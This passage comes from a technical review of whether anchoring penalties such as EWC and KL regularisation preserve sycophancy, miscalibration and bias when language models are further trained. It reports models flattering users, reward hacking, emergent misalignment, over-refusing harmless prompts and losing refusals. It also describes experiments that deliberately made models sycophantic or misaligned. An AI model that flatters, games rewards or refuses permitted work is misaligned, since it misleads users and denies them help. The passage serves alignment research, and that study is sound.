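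The evidence on faces is mixed. In Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on balanced data left no visible trace of the first task's sex bias, while methods that favoured stability preserved it. This test is closer to correcting a language model than the colour test is, because both tasks used the same two labels and the new data made the old shortcut useless. But Salman and colleagues also trained networks on CelebA with a bias linking sex and age, then fine-tuned them on balanced faces, and the bias persisted even when every layer could change. The two groups used different training algorithms and numbers of passes through the data, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

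### When the new training is biased

The penalty helps protect against bias when the order of the tasks is reversed. When the first task was unbiased and the second was biased, the new bias affected the network's answers on the first task. Lee and colleagues found that this happened most with fine-tuning and least at settings that favoured stability.

Earlier training can also make a network less likely to pick up a new shortcut. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, trained networks on ordinary photographs and then on new classes, two of which had a magenta patch on every image. A network trained only on the second set was slightly more accurate on those two classes with the patch visible (62.8%) than with it covered (60.8%). With EWC, accuracy was 60.6% with the patch visible and 69.1% with it covered, so the patch distracted the network instead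 of serving as a shortcut. Plain fine-tuning gave almost the same result (60.0% and 69.5%), which suggests that the earlier training, not the EWC penalty, was responsible.

When every task in a sequence has some bias, the forward and backward effects mix. In a sequence of ten colour tasks with randomly chosen levels of bias, Lee and colleagues measured an average flip rate of 46.65% with EWC and 51.96% with fine-tuning. Training with EWC therefore produced slightly less bias, which seems to contradict the two-task results.

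The comparison is hard to interpret, however. The average covers all ten tasks, including the nine that later training could damage, and the flip rate counts only images that the network first classified correctly. In the 2024 version, the fine-tuned network classified about a fifth of the images correctly, roughly half as many as the network trained with EWC.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average flip rate |
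|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.5% | 52.9% |
| EWC | 41.1% | 46.2% |
| Memory aware synapses | 50.6% | 41.1% |
| Learning without forgetting | 67.8% | 28.3% |
| Replay of 2,000 stored images | 67.9% | 25.6% |

In these results, methods with less forgetting also had lower flip rates, so some of EWC's apparent advantage may come from retaining the ability to recognise the objects. The standard deviation of fine-tuning's flip rate was about 11 points, larger than the difference between fine-tuning and EWC. On a sequence of eight CelebA tasks, where the two methods were about equally accurate, the bias measure was 28.4% for EWC and 27.0% for fine-tuning, a difference that is also too small to distinguish them.

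### Biases that should cancel

If two tasks have opposite biases, a network trained on both together should learn to ignore the misleading feature. *Where is the Truth?* (2024) derives a similar result for many sets of tasks whose spurious correlations vary. Networks can easily ignore these correlations when they train on all the tasks jointly, but have much more difficulty when they train on one task at a time. EWC aims to approximate joint training, so one might expect a more accurate version to help.

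Lee and colleagues trained a network on faces in which nearly all the old people were men and nearly all the young people were women, and then on faces with the opposite pattern. The network could replay the whole first set while it learned the second, which comes close to joint training. When the two sets were otherwise alike, the biases cancelled, leaving an accuracy gap of about 3 points between men and women.

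The result was very different when the people in the first set had closed mouths and those in the second had slightly open ones. The gap was 63 points on the first task and 44 on the second, because the network had learned both rules and applied one or the other depending on the mouth. It classified 163 of 250 old women with closed mouths as young, and 158 of 250 young women with slightly open mouths as old.

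This could also happen to a language model. If the corrective examples all have a recognisable style, the model might learn to be accurate in conversations of that style and keep flattering users in others. Even a penalty that reproduced joint training perfectly would not prevent this.

### Training on wrong labels

The labels in all of these experiments were correct, unlike ratings that reward flattery. *FlatManifold* (2026) states in its review of earlier work that penalties such as EWC treat mislabelled examples as correct and freeze the damaged parameters. Measured results are more mixed.

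Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ErrorEraser*, trained networks on sequences of five tasks, with half the labels wrong in the affected tasks. The table shows their results for EWC. Forgetting is the average accuracy a network loses on a task after learning it.

| Dataset | Final accuracy, clean labels | Final accuracy, wrong labels | Forgetting, clean labels | Forgetting, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
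| MNIST | 98.6% | 91.0% | 1.5 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 69.5% | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.0% | 32.8% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Wrong labels did clear damage on two of the datasets and almost none on the third. Forgetting rose sharply on MNIST but fell a little on CIFAR-10. Cao and colleagues explain that the forgetting score measures only the gap between a network's accuracy on a task when it learns it and its accuracy on that task at the end, so the score can be low on bad data if the two accuracies are similar.

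They also ran a version in which only the first CIFAR-10 task had wrong labels. These networks forgot more of the first task and learned the later, correctly labelled tasks less well than networks trained on correct labels from the start. When classifying animals, they focused more on the background and less on the face. Training for longer on the new tasks can cover up the old errors, but Cao and colleagues found that this tripled the computation required, and they warn that it can make the network overfit the new data.

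Errors in an early task can harm later learning under EWC, but these results don't show that EWC preserves the errors. A fall in accuracy could mean that the network repeats the wrong answers it was taught, or that it has become worse at recognising the images in general. To tell which, researchers would have to count how often it gives the specific wrong labels it was trained on. Wiest's flipped-label experiment also measured accuracy on clean labels, so it can't distinguish the two explanations either.

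*May the Forgetting Be with You* (Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses forgetting to separate clean and mislabelled examples in the store of old data that a network revisits. This presumably depends on networks forgetting the two kinds differently, and a strong penalty against forgetting might make that difference harder to detect.

### From images to text

Lee and colleagues repeated the two-task test on text. The network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It trained first on MultiNLI, where contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "no", so a network can learn to treat those words as a sign of contradiction. The network then trained on WaNLI, a second dataset for the same task. As with the images, the bias carried over to an extent that depended on the balance between stability and plasticity.

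A direct correction can still succeed under EWC. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) studied classifiers that check claims against Wikipedia passages. The classifiers had learned to guess the verdict from the wording of the claim alone. To correct this, Thorne and Vlachos trained them on about 700 examples in which one passage supports a claim and another refutes it, so the claim's wording does not indicate the verdict. They tested BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, on further examples of this kind and on the original task.

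| Training | BERT, corrective test | BERT, original task | RoBERTa, corrective test | RoBERTa, original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 74.8% | 86.9% | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 82.5% |
| Equal pull on every parameter | 86.7% | 79.9% | 91.0% | 83.1% |
| EWC | 85.1% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 85.1% |
| Old and new data together | 79.2% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 88.1% |

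With EWC, BERT improved 84% as much as it did with fine-tuning, and RoBERTa improved 89% as much. Both lost a little over half as much accuracy on the original task as with fine-tuning. This was a favourable test, because Thorne and Vlachos chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on the corrective data. The original task also contains the bias, so some of the accuracy EWC preserved there may have come from the old shortcut.

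Joint training corrected the models less than EWC did. The corrective examples made up less than 1% of the combined data, and the original examples largely outweighed them. A version of EWC that matched joint training exactly would share this weakness.

A test for sycophancy would use the user's stated opinion in place of colour. Researchers could take questions that a language model answers correctly, add a user's wrong opinion to each, and count how many answers change to match it. The training data can also contain a similar shortcut, because agreeing with users usually gives the correct answer if they are right most of the time. Further training on unrelated tasks may do little to remove this habit. The classifier results make it plausible that an anchoring penalty would help it survive, particularly when the new data do not contradict it.

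These experiments can't show how large the effect would be in a modern language model. Lee and colleagues trained their image networks from scratch and planted biases as strong as 99%, while a language model starts by training on a large, varied body of text that contains both flattery and disagreement. A language model also writes open-ended answers, so a correction has to work across far more situations than in a ten-class classifier. The experiments reveal even less about miscalibration. A flip rate counts only changes in the network's top answer, so a network could go from 60% to 99% confidence in its mistakes without changing its flip rate.

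## Sycophancy and miscalibration in anchored language models

In the classifier experiments, researchers introduced the bias on purpose, but language models can become sycophantic and overconfident through ordinary training, often at the stage meant to make them more helpful. Any later training stage that anchors to such a model starts with those faults.

### How preference training produces the two faults

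Preference training can amplify raters' bias towards agreement, and Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the effect depends on where the model starts. Let p be the probability that the model agrees with a false claim before preference training, and β the strength of the KL penalty. When the penalty is strong, the probability of agreeing changes by about

p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

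If the difference in reward is a tenth of β, p rises by 2.5 percentage points when it starts at 0.5, but by only 0.1 of a point when it starts at 0.01. A model that reliably gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, is therefore hard to make sycophantic.

With a weak penalty, a few responses with very high rewards can determine what the model learns. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while flattering responses earn 0 in 95% of cases and 4 in the other 5%. Corrections earn more on average (1 against 0.2). A model that starts out equally likely to correct or flatter ends up flattering 46% of the time if the penalty weight β is 4, but 58% of the time if β is 1. The anchor helps honesty here because it limits how far training can shift the model toward the few responses with the highest rewards.

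Sycophancy includes more than agreeing with false statements. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice and compared their answers with people's. The models validated the user in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%. When given each side of a conflict in turn, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong 48% of the time. *ELEPHANT* also found that the datasets used for preference training reward such behaviour. People's answers are only a rough standard, since some users need comfort more than criticism and many of these questions have no recorded right answer.

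Preference training can also distort a model's confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or with direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Both methods tend to make a model favour the preferred response more strongly than the raters did, as in the earlier example of a model trained on ratings.

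Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit spreads to questions that have nothing to do with preferences. On a multiple-choice question, the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is right. They found average gaps of 14% to 20% between confidence and accuracy in preference-trained models. Models that have only been pretrained on large amounts of text are typically well calibrated. These figures describe the probabilities models assign to the options A to D, not the confidence they express in words.

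The overconfidence doesn't seem necessary for better answers. In their theoretical analysis, a model whose accuracy is below a certain threshold can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, and they find that preference-trained models are typically below it. Further training on questions with known answers cut the gap to between 2% and 7%. An anchoring penalty centred on the preference-trained model would have resisted that change.

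### Which version of the model to anchor

The same penalty can therefore preserve calibration at one stage of training and miscalibration at the next. During preference training, the reference model tends to be better calibrated than the model being trained, so the KL penalty discourages overconfidence. If someone later adapts the resulting chatbot to legal work, using the original chatbot as the reference model, the penalty discourages the adapted model from regaining calibration.

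Suppose a pretrained model gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Preference training then raises the probability to 0.9 without making the answers more accurate.

| Reference model | KL penalty for staying at 0.9 | KL penalty for returning to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.12 | 0 |
| Preference-trained | 0 | 0.15 |

Anchoring to the pretrained version has drawbacks, since that version may follow instructions poorly or fail to refuse dangerous requests. It may also be impossible because, as Xiao and colleagues note, people who adapt a model often have only the final, preference-trained version.

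The table shows predictions. Xiao and colleagues compared models at successive stages, but did not train one model further under two different anchors and compare the resulting calibration. That experiment would take fairly little compute with an openly available model whose developer has released both versions needed as anchors.

### Preserving refusals with EWC

Some researchers have used EWC to preserve a language model's refusals of harmful requests during further training. *Unforgotten Safety* describes a company that trains a model to be safe and then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. The researchers first trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on maths problems, film-review sentiment or computer code, using EWC with the safe model as the anchor point.

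They measured how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards, averaged over three sets of requests. The table compares EWC with ordinary fine-tuning, a version of learning without forgetting that matches the old model's internal activations, and dark experience replay, which stores old safety prompts along with the safe model's output scores.

| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded, after maths | After sentiment | After code | Score on coding test |
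|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC preserved refusals in all three cases, but unevenly. After the maths training, nearly half of the harmful requests still succeeded. After the coding training, EWC kept most of the refusals, but the model learned much less code. This matches the earlier calculations, in which the same penalty could constrain one behaviour loosely and another almost rigidly.

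A model that keeps its proper refusals after fine-tuning could also keep a tendency to refuse too much. It might turn down a question about how to kill a computer process because it resembles a question about killing a person. *Unforgotten Safety* tested for such excessive refusals after fine-tuning on data that included some harmful examples, but the three protective methods it tested did not include EWC. Models trained with dark experience replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts, compared with 1% to 3% for learning without forgetting and about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that replaying safety data made the model more cautious. The comparison leaves out the safe model before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the excessive refusal was already there.

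The tests with harmful data also show that an anchor can fail abruptly. With learning without forgetting, 2.7% of harmful requests succeeded when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, but 55.6% succeeded when the share was a fifth. The anchor in these tests was protecting good behaviour from harmful data. Corrective data might just as suddenly overcome an anchor that preserves a fault, so an experiment with only one amount of corrective data could give a misleading picture of how firmly the fault is held.

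AlignGuard-LoRA also uses a Fisher penalty to preserve refusals. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, designed it for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. They compute the observed-label Fisher, find the directions in which it is largest, and split each update into a part along those directions and a remainder. They apply the Fisher penalty to the part along these sensitive directions, and add terms that restrain the remainder and discourage overlap between the two parts.

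To test it, Das and colleagues built a set of 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them harmless general questions and half harmful requests. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3 on a range of language tasks and measured how often it still refused the harmful requests and how likely its responses were to be toxic. The loss of safety was up to 50% smaller than with standard fine-tuning, with little drop in performance on the new tasks.

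Neither study reports a measure of sycophancy. Das and colleagues used HELM, a set of tests that covers calibration among other criteria, but their main results compare only overall scores. They acknowledge that their method focuses on refusal and that a model can score well on refusal and toxicity but still be misaligned. Both studies show that a Fisher penalty can preserve a behaviour the researchers wanted, but a model could have kept its flattery and overconfidence under the same penalty without affecting either study's main results.

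### When the starting model is good

An anchor can also stop a model from becoming sycophantic. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma, a small Google model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct. The model got better at maths, but it also started confirming wrong answers. It did this on other maths questions too and, to a lesser extent, on questions about capital cities and medicine. Azarbal and colleagues counted a response as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked plainly, so ignorance does not explain the result.

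They then tried to keep the gain in maths without the sycophancy, using conversations in which an assistant rejects a user's false claim about a capital city as examples of good behaviour. One method added a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original version on these conversations. It gave promising results, as did a similar penalty on the model's internal activations. A third method removed any part of the maths update that pointed along the gradient on these conversations, and it had the best balance between improving maths and limiting sycophancy. The differences between methods are uncertain because results varied widely over six runs.

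In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects. The KL penalty, using about 300 examples of good behaviour, was among the best methods. Adding those examples to the training data helped only when the researchers gave them extra weight, and then the model learned the intended task less well.

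The starting model's behavior was worth preserving in this second experiment, because none of its answers to the general questions scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment before training. But a KL penalty doesn't check whether the original behavior is good. If the original Gemma had agreed with false claims about capitals 20% of the time, the penalty would have pulled the trained model towards 20%, while training directly on the rejections would have pulled it towards zero.

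The choice of examples also mattered, since only examples of divisor problems protected the model on those problems, and examples about capitals did not. So a penalty based on one kind of conversation may do little to preserve behavior or obstruct changes in another, which would leave room to correct sycophancy on subjects the penalty's examples don't cover.

Azarbal and colleagues also show why developers might want to use a penalty when correcting a model. They taught Gemma a rule that assigned colours to points, each paired with a word such as "table" or "happy". They then reversed the colours for points paired with words describing positive emotions. The model learned the reversal, but its accuracy on points with any other kind of word fell to zero. A narrow correction to a language model's sycophancy could spread similarly and make the model contradict users who are right.

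Safe LoRA, one of Azarbal and colleagues' less successful methods, restricts updates using the difference in weights between an aligned model and its base version. They suggest that this difference is a good guide to refusal but perhaps not to sycophancy, which preference training may have increased.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar outputs to related prompts or to repeated attempts at the same prompt. Like an anchoring penalty, it usually needs no correct answers. But it compares the model's outputs with one another instead of with a fixed earlier version of the model, so it can make an existing fault worse.

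Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 60% of the time. If training samples three responses and teaches the model the majority answer, agreement rises to about 65%, and further rounds push it towards 100%. If agreement starts at 40%, the same procedure pushes it towards zero. An anchoring penalty alone would leave agreement at its starting rate in both cases.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 deliberately misaligned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had one of four faults: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work was scored), emergent misalignment (learning harmful behaviour from a narrow dataset and showing it much more widely), reliance on spurious correlations, or sycophancy. Africa and Mani adapted the divisor problems from Azarbal and colleagues to make the sycophantic models.

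| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

The two researchers suggest that sycophancy is a more stable behaviour than reward hacking. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. When they compared a small and a large model's training responses to the same prompts, the KL divergence was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. If so, making a model more consistent would strengthen its sycophancy.

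In a control experiment that complicates this account, models were trained on their own most likely responses, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking still decreased, but sycophancy hardly changed (down 0.7 percentage points). Sycophancy rose with methods that scored or revised the responses, by 4.2 points with one and 7.8 with another. Selecting or revising responses therefore seems to affect sycophancy, whereas training on self-generated text may be enough to reduce reward hacking.

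The result also depends heavily on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the researchers made them sycophantic, but had almost no effect in the instruction-tuned versions. Preference training can make a model more sycophantic, but in this experiment it was associated with greater resistance to a further increase. The researchers induced the faults artificially, and language models judged many of the responses, so the figures may not apply to a deployed chatbot.

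Refusals also weakened. On a standard test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. An anchoring penalty with safe responses among its inputs would have resisted this change.

### Retraining a sycophantic model

A series of blog posts addresses the question of a bad anchor more directly. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering responses to factual questions, then tried to undo the damage with different methods, some of which kept the sycophantic model as a reference. A larger model judged more than 20,000 responses from each version. The overall score combines agreeing with wrong suggestions, abandoning correct answers when challenged, and flattering poor work.

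The first attempt used DPO. For each pair of responses, DPO takes the log-probability of the honest response minus that of the flattering one, and compares this margin between the model being trained and a frozen reference model. The further the trained model's margin exceeds the reference's, the weaker the update.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* explains that if the reference prefers the worse response, the updates start to fade as soon as the model improves on the reference, even if the model still prefers the worse response. Suppose the reference is the agreeing model, which gives the worse response a probability of 0.95. Once training has lowered that probability to 0.73, the update has only a quarter of its initial strength if β = 1. If β = 0.1, as in the blog's DPO runs, it still has 90%, though the log-probabilities of whole responses usually differ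 by more than in this one-word case.

DPO nevertheless brought the sycophancy score almost back to its original level. But the model still agreed with wrong suggestions more often than the original Qwen3-8B did. Retraining it on flattery made it sycophantic again within 5 steps, while the original model took about 50 to reach the same level. A simple classifier trained on the sycophantic model's internal activations could still predict better than chance when the DPO model would flatter.

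The next post, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, used the same pairs with SimPO, a method without a reference model. The score fell well below the original, and the classifier no longer worked. The author proposed that the sycophantic reference had limited how deeply DPO could change the model, but noted that the two methods differ in other ways, including how they treat long responses.

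*Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* reports a result that led its author to drop the hypothesis. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the same sycophantic reference as DPO but a different loss, and it changed the model's internal activations more than SimPO had, as measured by the classifier test. The larger change did not improve the model, since sycophancy was slightly higher than with DPO and accuracy on plain questions fell from 62% to 47%.

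That result concerned the depth of the internal change, and SimPO still had the best behaviour. Two later experiments matched SimPO's behaviour while keeping the reference. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace* used reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty towards the sycophantic model. *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried* used DPO again, with the same settings and a sycophantic reference, but changed the training pairs. A larger model rewrote the sycophantic model's own responses according to seven written principles, and these rewrites became the preferred responses.

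| Version of the model | Held near the sycophantic model? | Sycophancy score | Correct answers abandoned when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.256 | 26% |
| After training on flattery | – | 0.467 | 60% |
| DPO | Yes | 0.268 | 26% |
| SimPO | No | 0.176 | 10% |
| IPO | Yes | 0.281 | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, weakly | 0.169 | 8% |
| DPO with rewritten responses | Yes | 0.166 | 15% |
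| Imitating the rewritten responses | No | 0.348 | 39% |

The method with the lowest score used a sycophantic reference, and the method with the worst recovery used no reference. In these experiments, the quality of the training signal mattered more than the presence of an anchor. This fits the formula from Korbak and colleagues, in which even a modest reward for honesty can overcome a sycophantic starting point when β is small. The training signal was about as clear as it could be, because every preference pair favoured the honest response.

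These results come from one author's work on one small model. The model that rewrote the responses also judged the results, so it may have scored its own style too highly. The rewritten responses were about 10% longer, and DPO can reward length regardless of quality. The last two rows also come from a post in which the sycophantic model scored 0.447 instead of 0.467.

The evidence about internal change is weaker still. The classifier scored 0.503 on the SimPO model in the second post, 0.429 in the third and 0.676 in the fourth (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the claim that SimPO had removed the old pattern did not hold up. *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* reports that the classifier worked to some extent on all three retrained models tested, but it also worked on the original Qwen3-8B, which had never trained on the flattering responses. As the author says, such a test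 can detect a pattern without showing that the model uses it.

### The missing test of EWC

The blog experiments anchored the model's outputs and did not use EWC. There appears to be no published direct test of EWC on a language model known to be sycophantic, and there may be none on a miscalibrated one.

The closest experiment is still the one by Thorne and Vlachos, who corrected a bias in fact-checking classifiers and kept most of the correction under EWC. They recalculated the importance weights before each pass through the data, so those weights reflected the model as it changed. Standard EWC calculates them only once, before any of the fault has been corrected, so their result may not carry over to it, even for classifiers.

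A direct test would need little that is new. The divisor problems can make a small model sycophantic, and the sycophancy is easy to measure because each question has a definite answer and researchers can check whether the model knows it. They could compute EWC's importance weights from a mixture of true and false claims, then train copies of the model at several penalty strengths. Some copies would train on unrelated material, to see whether the sycophancy fades without correction, and others would train on corrections.

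At each penalty strength, the researchers would count how often the model still agreed with false claims and how often it still confirmed true ones. They would also compare its confidence with its accuracy before and after training, since a model could stop agreeing with false claims and remain just as overconfident. A run with no penalty would show how much of each behaviour survives without EWC. If stronger penalties preserved the wrong confirmations about as well as the right ones, that would support the claim that EWC preserves sycophancy as strongly as honesty. If the wrong confirmations disappeared much sooner, EWC would allow more correction than the one-parameter model suggests.

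## What a correctness-aware penalty would require

A more accurate Fisher matrix would not make EWC preserve a model's honesty while leaving its flattery free to change. That would take a penalty designed for a different purpose. Wiest describes the design of such penalties as a constrained problem, in which new training lowers its own loss while keeping some chosen quantity q(θ) within an acceptable set C:

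minimise L_new(θ) subject to q(θ) ∈ C

In practice, the constraint becomes a penalty that grows with the squared distance between q(θ) and C. EWC with the observed-label Fisher approximates the case where q is the change in each old example's loss and C contains only zero.

Someone has to choose which behaviour to protect before deriving the penalty. Wiest's warning about protecting the wrong behaviour also applies to choices that conflict. For example, a developer cannot make a sycophantic model keep all its old answers and also stop agreeing with false claims, because in some of those answers it agreed with false claims.

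Changing C is enough to make a penalty favour improvement. If C contains zero and all negative numbers, only a rise in an example's loss adds to the penalty. The table shows this penalty for the model that agrees with every claim with probability 0.95, although only 60% of the claims are true, calculated with verified labels and without the factor λ/2.

| Change in θ | Effect | Penalty on any change in loss (EWC) | Penalty on rises only |
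|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Less agreement | 0.0036 | 0.000015 |
| +0.1 | More agreement | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

EWC penalises increases and decreases in agreement equally, while the one-sided penalty is about 240 times as large for an increase as for a decrease. But a one-sided penalty is harder to store than EWC's single set of weights. Which examples count depends on the direction the parameters move, so training needs a separate gradient for every example.

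The one-sided penalty also depends entirely on its labels. If raters had labelled every claim "agree", it would penalise the model only for agreeing less.

A correctness-aware penalty therefore needs information from outside the penalty about whether a behaviour is right, and that information has to enter the calculation where it can change the outcome. Good and bad behaviour must also depend on the parameters differently enough that the penalty can preserve the good behaviour while letting the bad behaviour change.

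### A judgement from outside

Developers could get correctness judgements from several sources, which differ in cost, coverage and typical errors.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers | Low for maths and trivia, high if an expert has to check | Questions with a definite answer | Mistaken or outdated answer keys |
| Human ratings | Moderate | Almost any response | Approval of agreeable or confident answers |
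| Written principles, applied by a model | Low | Almost any response | Principles that reward politeness, and the model's own mistakes |
| Consistency checks | Low | Questions that can be asked in more than one way | Mistakes the model makes every time |

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Bad Neurons* that training on written principles or AI-generated preferences can reward polite agreement, as human raters can, because it still optimises for a policy or a preference instead of the truth. The seven principles in the blog experiments did reduce sycophancy, but a model that follows a principle such as "correct the user's mistakes" still has to know what the mistakes are.

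A consistency check for sycophancy compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion. If the answer changes and the user gave no evidence, the opinion probably caused the change. The check needs no answer key, but it would pass a model that wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia both times.

Miscalibration is harder to judge because it is a property of a set of answers. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, the number of correct ones will commonly fall between 65 and 75. Estimating its accuracy at that confidence level with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 verified answers. A penalty therefore can't rely on a judge that marks responses one at a time to detect miscalibration.

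The model's internal activity might also indicate whether a statement is correct. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the same heads responded to false statements whether the model was assessing a claim or answering a user who believed it.

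Pandey built a detector from this signal using sycophancy prompts and tested it on plain true and false statements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on three models but only 0.61 on the smallest. Pandey estimates that a practical monitor would need to score about 0.9 with few false alarms. Such a detector might flag cases where a model agrees with a claim it represents as false, but it would probably miss errors that the model represents as true.

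### When the judge caused the fault

A judgement is circular if it relies on the same ratings that trained the model to flatter. Suppose a developer has 1,000 old responses, 200 of them flattering, and wants to compute the importance weights from only the good ones. Flattery has its own parameter, and each flattering response adds 0.0475 to that parameter's importance weight before averaging. As in the earlier calculations, λ is 400 and the corrective data pull with h = 1.

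| Judge | Flattering responses kept | Honest responses kept | Share of the correction completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 21% |
| Independent judge, who passes 10% of the flattery and 90% of the honest responses | 20 | 720 | 66% |
| The original raters, who pass 90% of the flattery and 60% of the honest responses | 180 | 480 | 16% |

The independent judge makes mistakes but still triples the amount of correction. The original raters make the flattery harder to correct than it would be with no judge, because they remove a larger share of the honest responses than of the flattering ones.

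Using the same ratings to calculate the missing gradient would not help either. Training has already fitted the model to those ratings, so the gradient is zero and the penalty remains ordinary EWC. A developer might wrongly believe that the penalty checks for correctness.

A language model that replaces the raters may not be independent of them, since it may have learned from similar ratings. It may also favour agreement, as some reward models did on some of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested.

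If an independent judge's verdicts are used as the labels in the observed-label Fisher, even a few wrong ones could dominate it, as the flipped labels did in Wiest's experiment. Normalising the gradients would limit this effect, but it would also reduce the influence of the judge's correct objections.

### Four places for the judgement to enter

A developer could use the judgement to choose the examples for the Fisher calculation, adjust the importance weights, move the anchor point or add a gradient term.

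Choosing examples can be a matter of degree. Each old response can have a score c, close to 1 if the judge thinks it correct and close to 0 if not:

F_i = average over old pairs (x, y) of c(x, y) [∂ log p_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i]²

The formula for Improved EWC includes a non-negative weight for each example, and a correctness score could be used as that weight. Wiest tested a version that gives more weight to examples whose gradients differ from earlier ones.

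Adjusting the importance weights directly is cruder, because each F_i combines parameter i's importance to all the behaviours that use it. Lowering F_i therefore makes good and bad behaviour alike easier to change.

Neither method can correct a fault by itself, because the penalty's slope is zero at θ* whatever the value of F_i. If the new data don't involve flattery, a parameter that controls only flattery stays where it is even if its weight is zero. A negative weight would not solve this. The penalty would push the parameter only after it had moved, and then further in the same direction, which could be towards more flattery.

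Correcting the fault through the penalty requires a slope at θ*, and an added gradient term supplies one. If g is the gradient of the verified loss and H is its curvature, completing the square gives

gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ = ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀ H (δ + H⁻¹g) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

The last term doesn't depend on δ, so adding the gradient moves the anchor to θ* − H⁻¹g, provided that λ multiplies both terms.

To compare the options, suppose earlier training wrongly left a parameter at 0 when its correct value is 1. The product λF is 1 unless the developer lowers the weight. New data that involve the fault pull the parameter with h = 1, either towards the correct value or towards −1, which would make the fault worse. The table shows where the parameter ends up.

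| Penalty | New data don't involve the fault | New data correct it | New data make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EWC | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight lowered to zero | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Anchor moved to 1, or equivalent gradient added | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the weight helps only if training on the new data moves the parameter towards its correct value, and it also removes the protection against a worse fault. Moving the anchor requires a substantial weight, because the penalty then pulls the parameter towards the correct value. Lowering the weight as well would cancel much of the correction.

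The formula for the new anchor can also overshoot badly. With the full step of 7.4, the agreeing model would agree with about 1% of claims when 60% are true, and its average verified loss would rise from 1.23 to 2.67. A third of the step would bring the probability of agreeing to 0.62, close to the ideal.

In a large network, H may also be close to zero in some directions, which would make H⁻¹g extremely long. Developers would therefore have to try shorter steps and check each on verified examples. They could instead train the model on those examples and use the result as the new anchor.

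### Two behaviours that share their parameters

Even a perfect judgement at a suitable entry point may fail if the penalty can't separate the honest behaviour from the flattery. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the honest behaviour depends on θ₁ + θ₂ while the flattery depends on θ₁ − θ₂. Raising both parameters by 1 changes only the honest behaviour, while raising θ₁ by 1 and lowering θ₂ by 1 changes only the flattery.

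Suppose a perfect judge removes every flattering example, and the developer computes the Fisher matrix from the honest ones. With a convenient scale, all four entries of the matrix are 1. With λ = 1, the full penalty is

½ δᵀFδ = ½ (δ₁ + δ₂)²

EWC keeps only the diagonal entries, which gives

½ (δ₁² + δ₂²)

| Direction of change | What changes | Full penalty | Diagonal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
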